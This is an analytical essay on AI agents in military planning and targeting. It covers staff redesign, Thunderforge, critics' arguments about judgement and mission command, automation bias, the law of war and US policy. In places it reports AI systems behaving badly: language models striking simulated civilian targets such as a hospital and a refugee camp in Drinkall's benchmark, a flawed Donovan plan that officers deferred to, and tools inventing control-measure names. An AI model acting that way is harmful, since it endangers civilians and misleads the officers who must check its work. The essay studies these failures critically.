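The commander may not need to choose yet. If the northern and southern roads run together for the first 20 kilometres, the brigade can leave at once and the commander can decide when it reaches the fork at 7 a.m. The quick replan gives a drone an extra hour to watch the reserve division. If the drone shows by 7 a.m. which way the reserve is going, the commander can take the better option in either case, and the chance of success rises to 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 55 = 70 per cent.

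### A smaller staff

If software takes over much of this work, headquarters may need a different structure. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the present structure is obsolete. Modern headquarters divide their officers into numbered sections, such as J2 for intelligence, J3 for operations and J4 for logistics. The system dates from reforms in Napoleon's France, which the Prussians later refined.

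Jensen and Strohmeyer object that staff sections work in sequence. Intelligence officers pass their findings to operations, which then tells logistics what it needs, so new intelligence takes a long time to reach logistics. Armies have added people as war has become more complicated, which Jensen calls the "Napoleonic staff trap" in The Conversation (2025). A big headquarters is also a good target, and Chinese doctrine aims to paralyse American decision-making with cyber attacks, jamming and long-range missiles. Jensen and Strohmeyer think AI agents would let a much smaller staff make decisions in minutes that now take days.

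They propose three replacements, each borrowing from a different sociologist's theory of how people and groups work together. Their running example is a unit defending a ridge and a river.

The networked staff keeps the familiar sections but gives each one an AI agent. A few intelligence officers and their agent work out where the enemy might attack. The intelligence agent sends their assessment to the agent for artillery and missiles, which plans where to fire and checks the plan against the ammunition in stock. People review the agents' work, which catches errors but may slow planning.

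The relational staff needs the fewest people. Separate clusters of agents each write a whole plan within seconds, and a human "switcher", probably the commander, compares them. One cluster might plan to hold the ridge while another plans an early attack to disrupt the enemy's preparations. The arrangement depends heavily on the switcher, who must know enough to ask good questions and would be a prime target for the enemy.

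The adaptive staff abandons the sections and organises its work as a loop of planning, execution and assessment. Officers work with a planning agent on the defence of the ridge. Other agents keep adjusting the plan as supplies, unit readiness and the enemy's line of approach change, and send the results back to the officers. Of the three, this comes closest to the living plan that the Pentagon wanted in 2005.

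To compare the models, Jensen and Strohmeyer loaded more than 200 texts on doctrine, staff history and sociology into Donovan, a software platform from the AI company Scale AI. They then gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The chatbots developed the three ideas, listed their strengths and weaknesses, and assessed how each staff would cope with a Chinese blockade, a campaign of missile and air strikes, and an amphibious landing. In three workshops, groups of about ten experienced officers discussed the answers. The chatbots also gave scores, 90 for each staff model, with these averages:

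| Staff model | Blockade | Firepower strike | Landing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

The chatbots rated the adaptive staff highest overall, on the grounds that constant feedback would help it reorganise while China attacked its networks. In the landing scenario they rated the relational staff higher, describing it as better at coordinating land, sea and air forces through a human decision-maker. The adaptive staff's three scenario scores average 4.23, so its published overall score of 4.39 looks like a mistake, but it ranks first with either figure.

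This is weak evidence. The chatbots scored written descriptions that chatbots had helped to write, and no staff planned an operation. Jensen and Strohmeyer stress that the differences are statistically significant, but because the scores are repeated answers from three chatbots, the significance mainly shows that the chatbots were consistent. They also didn't score the existing staff system, so the study cannot support one of its headline findings, that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than today's large ones. Elsewhere they are more careful, calling the results illustrative, asking for several years of experiments, and conceding that a human switcher might be safer early in a blockade, when a misread signal could start a war.

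The report also has backers with a stake in its conclusions. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office funded it, as Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge on its CSIS web page, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. Strohmeyer is director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon. Strohmeyer previously ran a series of experiments for the same AI office, and one of the report's main recommendations is to build on them. *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer, 2025) had already made a public case for AI agents in war, and Tadross heads Scale AI's public-sector business. To its credit, Scale AI has since called for every major US wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without AI agents, a comparison the CSIS study lacks.

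Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, make a narrower argument that is easier to accept. They would shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and largely keep the part that coordinates it and is accountable for the result. They would start with the running estimate, each staff section's continually updated assessment of its own area. A logistics section, for example, must always know how much fuel it has and how long that will last. Officers spend much of their time on such estimates. In a 2025 Air Force trial, an AI tool did the harder job of drafting courses of action in under a minute, though its supplier had cleaned the data first.

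A smaller headquarters can spread out more easily and gives off fewer radio signals, so it is harder for the enemy to find. Richards and Arrington also see a drawback, because spare people help a headquarters keep going when it loses its network or a section chief in the middle of a crisis. They suggest that the Pentagon try the idea in one headquarters first.

### Thunderforge and the combatant commands

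Thunderforge is the main US attempt to bring AI agents into high-level planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for it. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the system combines Scale AI's agents with Microsoft's language models and the weapons company Anduril's software platform, Lattice. Its first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. The unit told Defense One (2025) that Thunderforge would help develop campaigns, allocate resources across a whole region and make strategic assessments, so it works at the level where headquarters write OPLANs.

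Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) explains how the prototype works. A planner types a question in ordinary language. Agents pass it to one or more military simulators, collect the results and write them up. If a result looks interesting, other agents can change the inputs and run the simulation again. One of the first simulators Scale AI connected was SAFE-SiM, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It models a campaign from the seabed to space faster than real time.

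The strongest argument for Thunderforge is that, without it, staffs in a crisis may often run no wargame at all. The Pentagon already owns hundreds of simulation models, but only a small group of specialists can run them, and a run can take days. Scale AI says that modelling is often the first thing staffs drop in a crisis. If so, even a mediocre simulation might catch something planners would otherwise miss. Agents could also test far more branches than people can. Playing each of the 243 paths in the earlier example 100 times would take 24,300 runs, and Scale AI hopes to run hundreds of thousands.

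Scale AI advertises more than its product can do. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on the company's blog, Tadross and Jonker (2026) announce "the death of the static binder" and plans that "self-heal as the battlefield changes." The longer paper they were promoting describes plans that update themselves from live sensor data as "not yet a capability". In January 2026, then, Thunderforge offered planners more options and quicker simulations, but a person still had to notice that the plan needed changing.

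At that point both commands were still testing the system. By October they were using it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an item in the trade publication Breaking Defense. (Indo-Pacific Command had by then gone back to its old name, Pacific Command, according to ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*.) The item also reports that planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster in tests by an unnamed research organisation. It then describes a new Scale AI eBook, and the same figure appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page that advertises the book. The commands could quite plausibly have moved from testing to regular use within nine months, but the claim that they did seems to come from the supplier.

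In November 2025, US Space Command brought together more than 70 leaders to work on its 2026 campaign order with three AI tools, according to the command's own account, *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026). Staff first gathered the relevant doctrine and manuals so that the tools would work from accurate material. Four teams then each took a different view of the command's job. For example, one treated Space Command as the main force with others in support, and another concentrated on work with allies. The teams switched tools after the first day to compare them. Each team had to draft a concept of operations using a method that one organiser called "AI generated, human curated," in which officers checked what the software wrote.

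The organisers were pleased with the number and variety of the options. That supports the claim that AI gives planners more to choose from, although some of the variety must have come from the four viewpoints, which people chose. The summit could not show much about adaptation, because the teams were writing an order for the coming year and no enemy was interfering with it.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, comes closer to replanning during a fight. According to Richards and Arrington, it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options within seconds, while people still select the targets. It handles battle management and targeting, where the question may be which aircraft to send in the next ten minutes.

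## The case for leaving planning judgement to people

Several of the officers who doubt that AI should do the planning have used it in their own headquarters. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, writes as a Marine planner at U.S. Forces Japan, where the staff used Anthropic's Claude through Maven for real campaign planning. Denzel found that it saved a great deal of labour, but doubts that it can set priorities. When two aims compete for the same forces, somebody has to choose which matters more, and more data cannot settle that choice.

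Suppose the force reopening the port has enough aircraft to protect its fuel ships or to delay the enemy's reserve division, but not both. Software can estimate how many ships the first choice would save and how many hours the second would gain. It cannot determine from those estimates how many ships an hour of delay is worth, because that depends on the risk the commander will accept. The commander could enter that weighting, but Denzel worries that nobody will. Language models tend to write balanced plans that give every objective a share, and such a plan looks finished enough to brief. Denzel has seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as an acceptable substitute for a decision.

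Denzel also describes a good use for the tools. U.S. Forces Japan looks after military readiness, relations with the ally and some diplomacy, often all at once. Planners had the models draft several accounts of the command's purpose. Each was tidy but failed in a different place, usually by putting one role beneath another. The planners concluded that no single account would fit and advised the commander to accept three separate roles. The example fits the argument a little awkwardly, because the commander declined to rank the roles, though Denzel says this kept priorities clear within each one. It does show that quick drafts helped people find where they had to use judgement.

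In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, worries about planners relying on what they can count. He cites the body count, the number of enemy dead, which the Pentagon under Robert McNamara used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and the total was a poor guide to the enemy's will to keep fighting. In a later study by Douglas Kinnard, only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. Gallitelli sees the same weakness in the scoring of COA-GPT, the US Army prototype, which leaves out morale and civilians and treats every unit's position as known.

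People made the body-count mistake without AI, so it hardly proves that people plan better than machines. Programmers could give COA-GPT a better scoring rule, but it would still cover only what somebody had put into numbers. Software that searches thousands of plans for the highest score will exploit whatever the rule omits.

### Command, control and intent

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) give the fullest statement of the doubters' case in *AI Command and Staff*, which draws on war games at the US Army War College. They start from Army doctrine, which treats command as an art and control as a science. Commanders practise the art when they use their authority with skill and imagination, drawing on experience, intuition and a sense of what tired soldiers can still do. The science consists of the procedures, staff processes and networks that help a commander understand the situation and carry out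 a decision. They accept AI as an aid to control but fear that an army absorbed in perfecting control will let the art of command decline.

They are especially protective of mission command, the US Army's philosophy of leadership, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to work out how. Suppose a battalion has orders to take a hill so that enemy guns there cannot fire on the beach, but arrives to find that the guns have moved to a nearby ridge. Under mission command, the battalion's commander can attack the ridge without waiting for new orders, because the purpose was to stop the guns firing on the beach.

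Mission command is therefore an older answer to the problem that AI-assisted replanning is meant to solve. The people nearest the change adapt to it without waiting for headquarters to rewrite the plan. This depends on trust and a shared understanding of the purpose. Wilcox and Metcalf think fast software tempts headquarters to centralise instead. If agents write and send orders to every lower headquarters, as Farnell and Coffey propose, the battalion might get a fresh order each hour and gradually stop making its own decisions. The software doesn't require this, and a headquarters could equally use it to explain its intent more clearly. Mission command also has limits. The battalion cannot attack the ridge if it needs artillery that a neighbouring unit is using, so somebody higher up has to decide who gets the guns.

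Wilcox and Metcalf's boldest claim is that language models cannot reason abductively "by the nature of their very design." They define abduction as drawing inferences about a problem that nobody has met before. Generative AI, they argue, works by induction, predicting from patterns in past data, while war keeps producing situations without precedent that call for abduction. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions from Korea to Ukraine and found no meaningful pattern in them.

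### Two exercises in July 2025

Wilcox and Metcalf support their case with two observations of Donovan, the Scale AI platform, which was running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The US Army War College had already tested Donovan in May 2025, in a classified war game about theatre-wide war plans, according to the college's *Issue Papers*. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that Donovan guessed at movement times instead of calculating them, reasoned poorly about geography and forgot earlier work unless users managed its memory. The faults remained because the programme that paid for the licences could not pay for repairs.

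On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a game set in the Pacific. Because of the earlier trouble, the organisers discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start. The team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound, but thirty minutes into the game the players discovered that it took no account of limited resources. One of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the flawed plan had anchored the team, so that its members stayed close to the first answer they saw. They were so slow to change course that they nearly lost the game.

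In the other exercise, on 1 July, new Army strategists had to propose a US policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, but both the students and Donovan left out Taiwan. The lead facilitator remarked that students had been forgetting Taiwan since it dropped out of the news. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it, and Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model could not add a consideration that nobody had given it.

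They fairly call this evidence "anecdotal and experiential", since neither exercise had a control group. A colonel's first sketch can anchor a team too, and Fallesen's review found that experienced planners usually take the first option that looks workable. A useful comparison would have given one team a flawed plan from Donovan and another the same plan from a respected officer. Without that, the Pacific game shows only that a team can fixate on an AI plan, and that at least one officer will defend it after its flaw is known.

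The Taiwan episode supports the claim about abduction even less. Taiwan's part in disputes between Washington and Beijing is one of the best-documented subjects in international politics, and it comes up thousands of times in the public text used to train a model. Donovan omitted a familiar subject, which is a real fault in a planning aid but doesn't show an inability to reason without precedent. The students made the same mistake, and the facilitator spotted it by induction, having seen earlier classes make it.

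### Reasoning without precedent

GPT-4o was already more than a year old in July 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. A claim about what models cannot do by design should also hold for the newer ones.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. Chollet (2026) reported in March that people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. At that point Wilcox and Metcalf's claim looked strong. A survey from the following month, *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), still described abductive reasoning in language models as at an early stage.

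By September the gap had closed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 99.9 per cent when it could keep its reasoning between requests, and 62.7 per cent when it could keep only the notes it chose to write. With its reasoning kept, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2, scored 100 per cent in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Language models can now work out the rules of a situation that nobody has described to them, so the claim that their design prevents this is wrong.

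War is harder than these games in ways that matter to planners. ARC Prize itself points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended real world. None of the games is designed to deceive the player. A player can also press a button to see what happens, but a commander who lands troops on the wrong beach cannot take them off and try again.

Other recent results are less flattering. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader and more usual definition of abduction, as inferring a plausible explanation from incomplete evidence. This includes a doctor diagnosing a well-known disease. In one test, eight models received evidence about a cyber-attack in four to six batches and named the group responsible after each. In 78.5 per cent of 400 runs, the model gave the same name every time. It corrected a wrong first answer by the end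 in only seven runs.

This looks much like the anchoring at the War College, except that here the model was stuck on its own first answer. A planning aid with that tendency would be bad at replanning, since it would keep explaining new sightings in terms of the attack it had first predicted. But the test used small and mid-range models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to a minimum, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models. It may be better evidence about the models a headquarters has, since secret networks do not always carry the newest ones, as the War College's use of GPT-4o showed.

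### What planners learn by planning

The argument about learning applies even if the models are excellent. Wilcox and Pfaff quote Dwight Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable." They reason that if planning is valuable to the people who do it, removing people from its main parts loses some of that value. The Marine Corps manual *Planning* similarly calls planning a learning activity that should leave a staff with a deeper understanding of the situation, even though few plans unfold as written.

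In the earlier example of the lost bridge, a staff that had worked through the routes itself would know the drawbacks of each one. If the enemy also destroyed the northern bridge, the staff could replan from what it already knew. A staff that had received only the finished plan would know little about the other routes. It would have to ask the software again, which it could not do if the enemy had jammed the network. Advocates want AI to help commanders adapt, but this argument implies that a ready-made plan may leave them less able to do so.

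Wilcox and Metcalf call the same thing ownership. They say a good staff officer treats the problem as their own, because they will have to brief the plan and soldiers will live with the result. Wilcox and Metcalf advise users who no longer understand a plan to stop and work without the machine until they do. They also fear that officers who hand routine staff work to software may never acquire the judgement that officers build over a career, partly by doing that work.

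The evidence that AI erodes planners' skills is thin, and some evidence points the other way. Just Security mentions a study which found that continuous use of AI might erode the skills of endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, but their work is very different from military planning. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a November 2025 war game at the Army's staff college in which AI reportedly encouraged novice planners to apply doctrine more deeply.

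*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports mixed results from the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, where some students had a language model for four planning exercises. The students used it most in mission analysis, while they were still gathering ideas. They were also keener to use it outside their own field. An artillery officer assigned to plan supplies was eager to use it, while experts working in their own specialities tended to find its answers redundant. The tool may be a good way to learn the basics of another job, but this also means it appealed most to the people least able to notice its mistakes. Students often asked one another instead when they could.

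Chapa and Cantu want teams to compare their work with the model's at fixed points in the process. Wilcox and Metcalf want people to think hard about the problem before they consult the model. Both could be right, provided the staff does its own thinking first.

One brigade of the 101st Airborne Division came close to that arrangement during a training exercise in Louisiana, according to an article by three of its staff officers for the Modern War Institute. The plans officer, the operations officer and the commander built the course of action by hand at a map. The plans officer then talked through the operation for about twenty minutes, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. The drafts contained invented names for control measures (the lines and points that coordinate units) and travel times that were wrong by up to an hour. The section chiefs caught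 these errors by checking everything, and it presumably helped that the staff already knew the plan.

### The checklist effect

Staffs can also complete every step of planning without learning much. Sookermany and Slensvik (2026), in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published by War on the Rocks, call this the checklist effect. They teach at Norway's staff college, where they have watched student teams follow the standard steps and quickly arrive at similar plans. The teams completed every template, yet many officers felt they only partly understood the problem. When the teachers made them stop and ask what kept the enemy fighting, or how its leaders thought about risk, their understanding often changed. Teams that spent longer on the problem reached markedly different conclusions about what the operation had to achieve.

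The effect exists without AI, as the comparison in The Forge also found. But when software fills in the templates within seconds, people lose the hours in which they might have noticed that they were using the wrong ones.

Sookermany and Slensvik also think AI will entrench one school of planning at the expense of others. Anglo-American planners look for the enemy's centre of gravity, the main source of its strength, by breaking the enemy down into capabilities, needs and weak points. Planners in the German school, where mission command originated, expect the commander to create a decisive point by recognising an opening and concentrating forces there. Soviet planners put pressure on the enemy's whole system, in depth and over a long period. Software that maps networks and finds patterns best suits the Anglo-American approach, so staffs may come to see every enemy as a network with a critical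 node. If the enemy has trained its brigades to fight on without orders, destroying a headquarters that the software identified as critical may achieve very little.

The warning is sensible, but it rests on the two teachers' own classes, and the different conclusions they report from the slower teams were not necessarily better. AI also seems less closely matched to one school than they suggest, since Soviet planning relied heavily on force ratios, supply and tempo, which computers handle well. A planner can ask a language model for a plan in each tradition and compare them, much as Denzel's team did with its rival accounts of the command, but somebody on the staff still has to know that the other traditions exist.

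### Who answers for the plan

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, ask whether a commander would stake thousands of lives on a strategy they expect to fail, based on all their training. Better models make this question harder. Wilcox and Metcalf cite the article as an example of the view that commanders may end up carrying out valid machine strategies that they cannot understand. They reply that a commander remains responsible for what happens, and cannot really command a process that moves faster than anyone can follow.

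Commanders keep that responsibility even when the software is good. Suppose a planning system were right 95 times in 100. A commander who followed it in one of the other five cases would still have to answer for the deaths, and "the system recommended it" would explain very little. However, a commander who always rejected its plans would lose battles that those plans could have won, and would have to answer for those losses too. Responsibility gives commanders a strong reason to understand a plan and be able to refuse it, but it does not settle who should write the first draft, since commanders have always signed plans that other people wrote.

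The brigade in Louisiana did not use AI to make decisions, which included setting the commander's intent, choosing the decisive operation, accepting risk, authorising fire and signing orders. Its officers advise other units to write such limits into their standing procedures before an operation begins, because a tired staff with a polished plan already on the screen will find it hard to impose limits then.

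## The case that faster targeting is unsafe

Commanders in the war with Iran made the final decisions, as the brigade's officers in Louisiana did. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Cooper wrote in a March 2026 post that *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes. Critics mostly accept that a person approves each strike, but they doubt that this person can still tell a good target from a bad one. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

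### How a bad target gets past a reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, notes that heavy workloads, time pressure and high stakes make it worse, and a wartime targeting staff faces all three. Suppose software marks a vehicle as a missile launcher with 94 per cent confidence, and an officer has one minute to decide whether to approve the strike. The officer can expect more blame for rejecting a real launcher that then fires than for approving a strike on a bus that the software had misidentified. The officer has also learned from experience that checking rarely finds an error. Software that is right 98 per cent of the time makes an average of one error in every fifty targets, and staying alert becomes harder as errors become rarer.

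Language models add to the problem. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, an April 2025 brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that they can present wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it. An officer who asks a model why the vehicle was identified as a launcher may get a fluent explanation even if the identification is wrong.

Old data can cause harm even when the software works as designed. For example, an analyst may have recorded a building as a barracks six years ago, but the soldiers have since left and a clinic has moved in. This morning's drone footage shows walls, a gate and some vehicles, which would fit either use. In a paper file, the next analyst would see the date on the old photograph. Once software has merged the old record with the new footage, the officer sees one map symbol with today's date and a high confidence score.

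A reviewer who could trace the score back to the old photograph might catch this, but that is difficult with many AI systems. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce very different outputs. With the more complex systems, people may be unable to work out afterwards why the system made a recommendation. The reviewer can then either accept the score or redo the analysis from the raw sources, which gives up the speed that justified using the software.

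Opacity also makes it hard to notice when a system is working outside the conditions engineers tested it in. A program that learned to recognise launchers in a desert may do badly in a snowy port full of timber lorries, yet its confidence scores will look the same. CSET separates predictions based on physical laws, such as where a shell will land, from predictions about people, which lack good models and direct observations, but a commander's screen may show both kinds side by side.

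The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, asked officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about such risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is partly reassuring because it shows that those teams had looked. The sample is tiny, and some projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring, a unit may not learn that its software has become unreliable until it strikes the wrong target.

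Many people would share responsibility for such a strike. An analyst recorded the barracks, a contractor merged the data, an engineer trained the model, a targeting officer passed the list and a commander approved the attack. Each could reasonably expect somebody else to have caught the error, and people check less carefully when they think others have already checked. Drinkall borrows the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a morally suspect act by blaming the algorithm.

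Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful strikes on civilians. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general had found that funding had ended for a platform that manages data on civilian harm, and that the senior committee on civilian harm no longer met.

### When the list changes after approval

Adaptive targeting brings further problems because the software keeps revising the target list. For example, a commander might approve a 3 a.m. strike on the railway bridge that analysts studied for weeks, using a small bomb when almost nobody is near. The aircraft is then sent on a more urgent job, and at 7 a.m. the software reschedules the strike for 8 a.m. with the only weapon available, a much larger bomb. The bridge is still listed as approved, but a commuter train crosses it at 8 a.m., and expected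 civilian deaths have risen from 2 to 35.

US forces use an estimate of this kind, the non-combatant casualty value, to decide who must approve a strike. Drinkall cites the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, who used leaked documents and testimony to put the threshold at 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Strikes with a higher estimate needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. Under that rule, the delay would have moved the decision about the bridge from a commander to one of them, provided that somebody recalculated the estimate.

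If the software changes the time, weapon or aim point of a random 5 per cent of entries each hour, then after ten hours only 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent, are still as the commander approved them. One remedy is to cancel an approval whenever one of these details changes. A list of 100 targets would then need five new approvals an hour, or one every twelve minutes, which an officer could handle. A list of 1,000 would need one every 72 seconds, and automation bias would become a problem again.

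The target list may also drift away from the commander's aim. Suppose the aim is to reopen the port within sixty days. The software ranks targets by a measurable quantity, so the staff chooses the number of hours each strike would delay the enemy's reserve division. Bridges and depots come first. Once those are destroyed, the rail yard moves to the top of the list, then the power station and finally the port's own fuel terminal, which the force will need. Every revision follows the rule correctly, and an officer who compares each list only with the previous one would see little wrong.

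Errors can also feed back into the system when the same sensors choose the targets and judge the results. A program that mistook a lorry for a launcher will probably classify the burnt wreck as a destroyed launcher, and the staff will record a success. If this happens with every mistake, the reported error rate will be close to zero, which will look to the commander like good evidence for checking less. If engineers train the next version on those records, it will learn to classify such lorries as launchers. An analyst who has not seen the original identification could break this loop, but only if the staff can spare one.

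### A simple model of wrongful strikes

A short formula shows how these problems combine:

wrongful strikes = N × e × (1 − c)

N is the number of targets the software proposes, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. The figures below are illustrative.

| Case | N | e | c | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 2 |
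| Hurried review | 1,000 | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| Careful review, more targets | 5,000 | 2% | 90% | 10 |
| Hurried review, more targets | 5,000 | 2% | 50% | 50 |
| Hurried review, better software | 1,000 | 0.4% | 50% | 2 |

If c, the share of errors that reviewers catch, falls from 90 to 50 per cent, the share that gets through rises from 10 to 50 per cent. To offset this, the software's error rate would have to fall to a fifth of what it was. Speed can also raise N, the number of targets, and lower c at the same time. Ten reviewers working twelve hours have about seven minutes for each of 1,000 targets, but less than a minute and a half for each of 5,000.

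The numbers in real wars are larger. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, with AI helping to rank targets and build strike packages. If the error rate before review were 2 per cent, 13,000 targets would mean 26 wrongful strikes after careful review and 130 after hurried review. These figures are only illustrative, because outsiders do not know the real e or c for Iran, and the Pentagon may not know them either. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that one Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Many of the 2,000 presumably moved information around, but some would have noticed mistakes.

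The model counts a strike on an empty shed the same as one on a full hospital, and it leaves out lawful strikes that still kill civilians. It also treats e and c as independent, but reviewers who look at the same merged picture as the software will tend to make the same mistakes. They would probably miss most errors like the barracks one.

### Language models choosing targets

Drinkall's benchmark, published in October 2025, measured what language models target when nobody reviews their choices. The same model ran all six imaginary countries in a 14-turn air war. Each turn, every country chose up to three of 30 possible actions, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The possible targets included military sites, five "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target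 a simulated death toll based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

Drinkall ran 90 simulations, 30 with each of three models. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one civilian target in 66.7 per cent of its runs and averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in about a third of its runs and averaged 1.50, and Google's Gemini-2.5 did so in 16.7 per cent and averaged 0.90. Across all the models, the average number of deaths per dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

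That increase may have a cause other than the drift that critics fear. The countries were fighting one another, so the models may have been answering rising violence with more violence, and no commander had given them an aim to drift from. The study also had no human players for comparison. A real system would presumably have the refugee camp on its no-strike list. All three models are now well behind the best ones. Drinkall presents the tolls as a way to compare models, not as forecasts of real harm.

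LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets almost four times as often as Gemini-2.5, and this was the only statistically significant difference in strike counts. If models in military use differ as much, replacing one with another could change e severalfold, and officers using the system might not notice.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war does not forbid AI targeting or limit how fast targeting can happen. Its main duties appear in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts the three principles that matter most here.

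Distinction requires forces to tell civilians and civilian objects from military targets, and to attack only the military targets. The law has no middle category for a bridge that soldiers and commuters both use. It is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. That balance depends on the hour and the weapon, so the 8 a.m. strike on the railway bridge needs a new judgement even though the bridge is the same.

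The third duty is precaution. People who plan or decide on an attack must take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, and must call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not military. These duties fall on people, so a commander can use a program to help carry them out but cannot delegate them to it.

Much therefore depends on what "feasible" means. A 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain and several other countries read the word the same way in Additional Protocol I. If a launcher will be gone in twenty minutes, an hour-long check is not practicable, so the law does not require it.

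Haste is harder to excuse when the attacker has chosen it. Suppose a commander wants 1,000 strikes a day and assigns ten reviewers. A reviewer could spend an hour checking a railway bridge, because the bridge will still be there tomorrow, and only the daily goal rules this out. The commander can answer that tempo is a military consideration too, since the enemy recovers between strikes. That is a serious answer when, for example, a force has to hit every air-defence radar at once. But if tempo alone were enough, commanders could escape the duty to check targets by ordering more strikes. The better reading is probably that chosen haste excuses a missing check only if speed brings some advantage against that particular target.

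Better software can also make the duty stricter. If a program can compare a target with the no-strike list and recent photographs in seconds, that check has become feasible, and a commander will find it hard to justify skipping it.

### The US rule on human judgement

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not define the appropriate level or require a person to approve every strike. The phrase is unchanged from the 2012 version. It has been central to the US position at the United Nations, according to an annotated copy of the directive by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase ambiguous.

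The directive does set demanding procedures. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They must approve a weapon again if its algorithms, intended targets or operating environment change substantially.

These rules apply only to weapons, so, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the directive leaves out software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The directive can require a new senior review after a substantial change to the algorithm inside an autonomous missile, but it does not require one after the same change to the program that put the barracks on the target list.

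On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the directive. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of revising it quickly, especially if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, and on 16 September Military Times still described the 2023 text as the rule.

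Congress may add its own rules. The Senate's defence bill would require human judgement by law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* observes that the bill does not describe what that judgement would look like. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called the Senate plan's prospects uncertain.

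### Anthropic and the Pentagon

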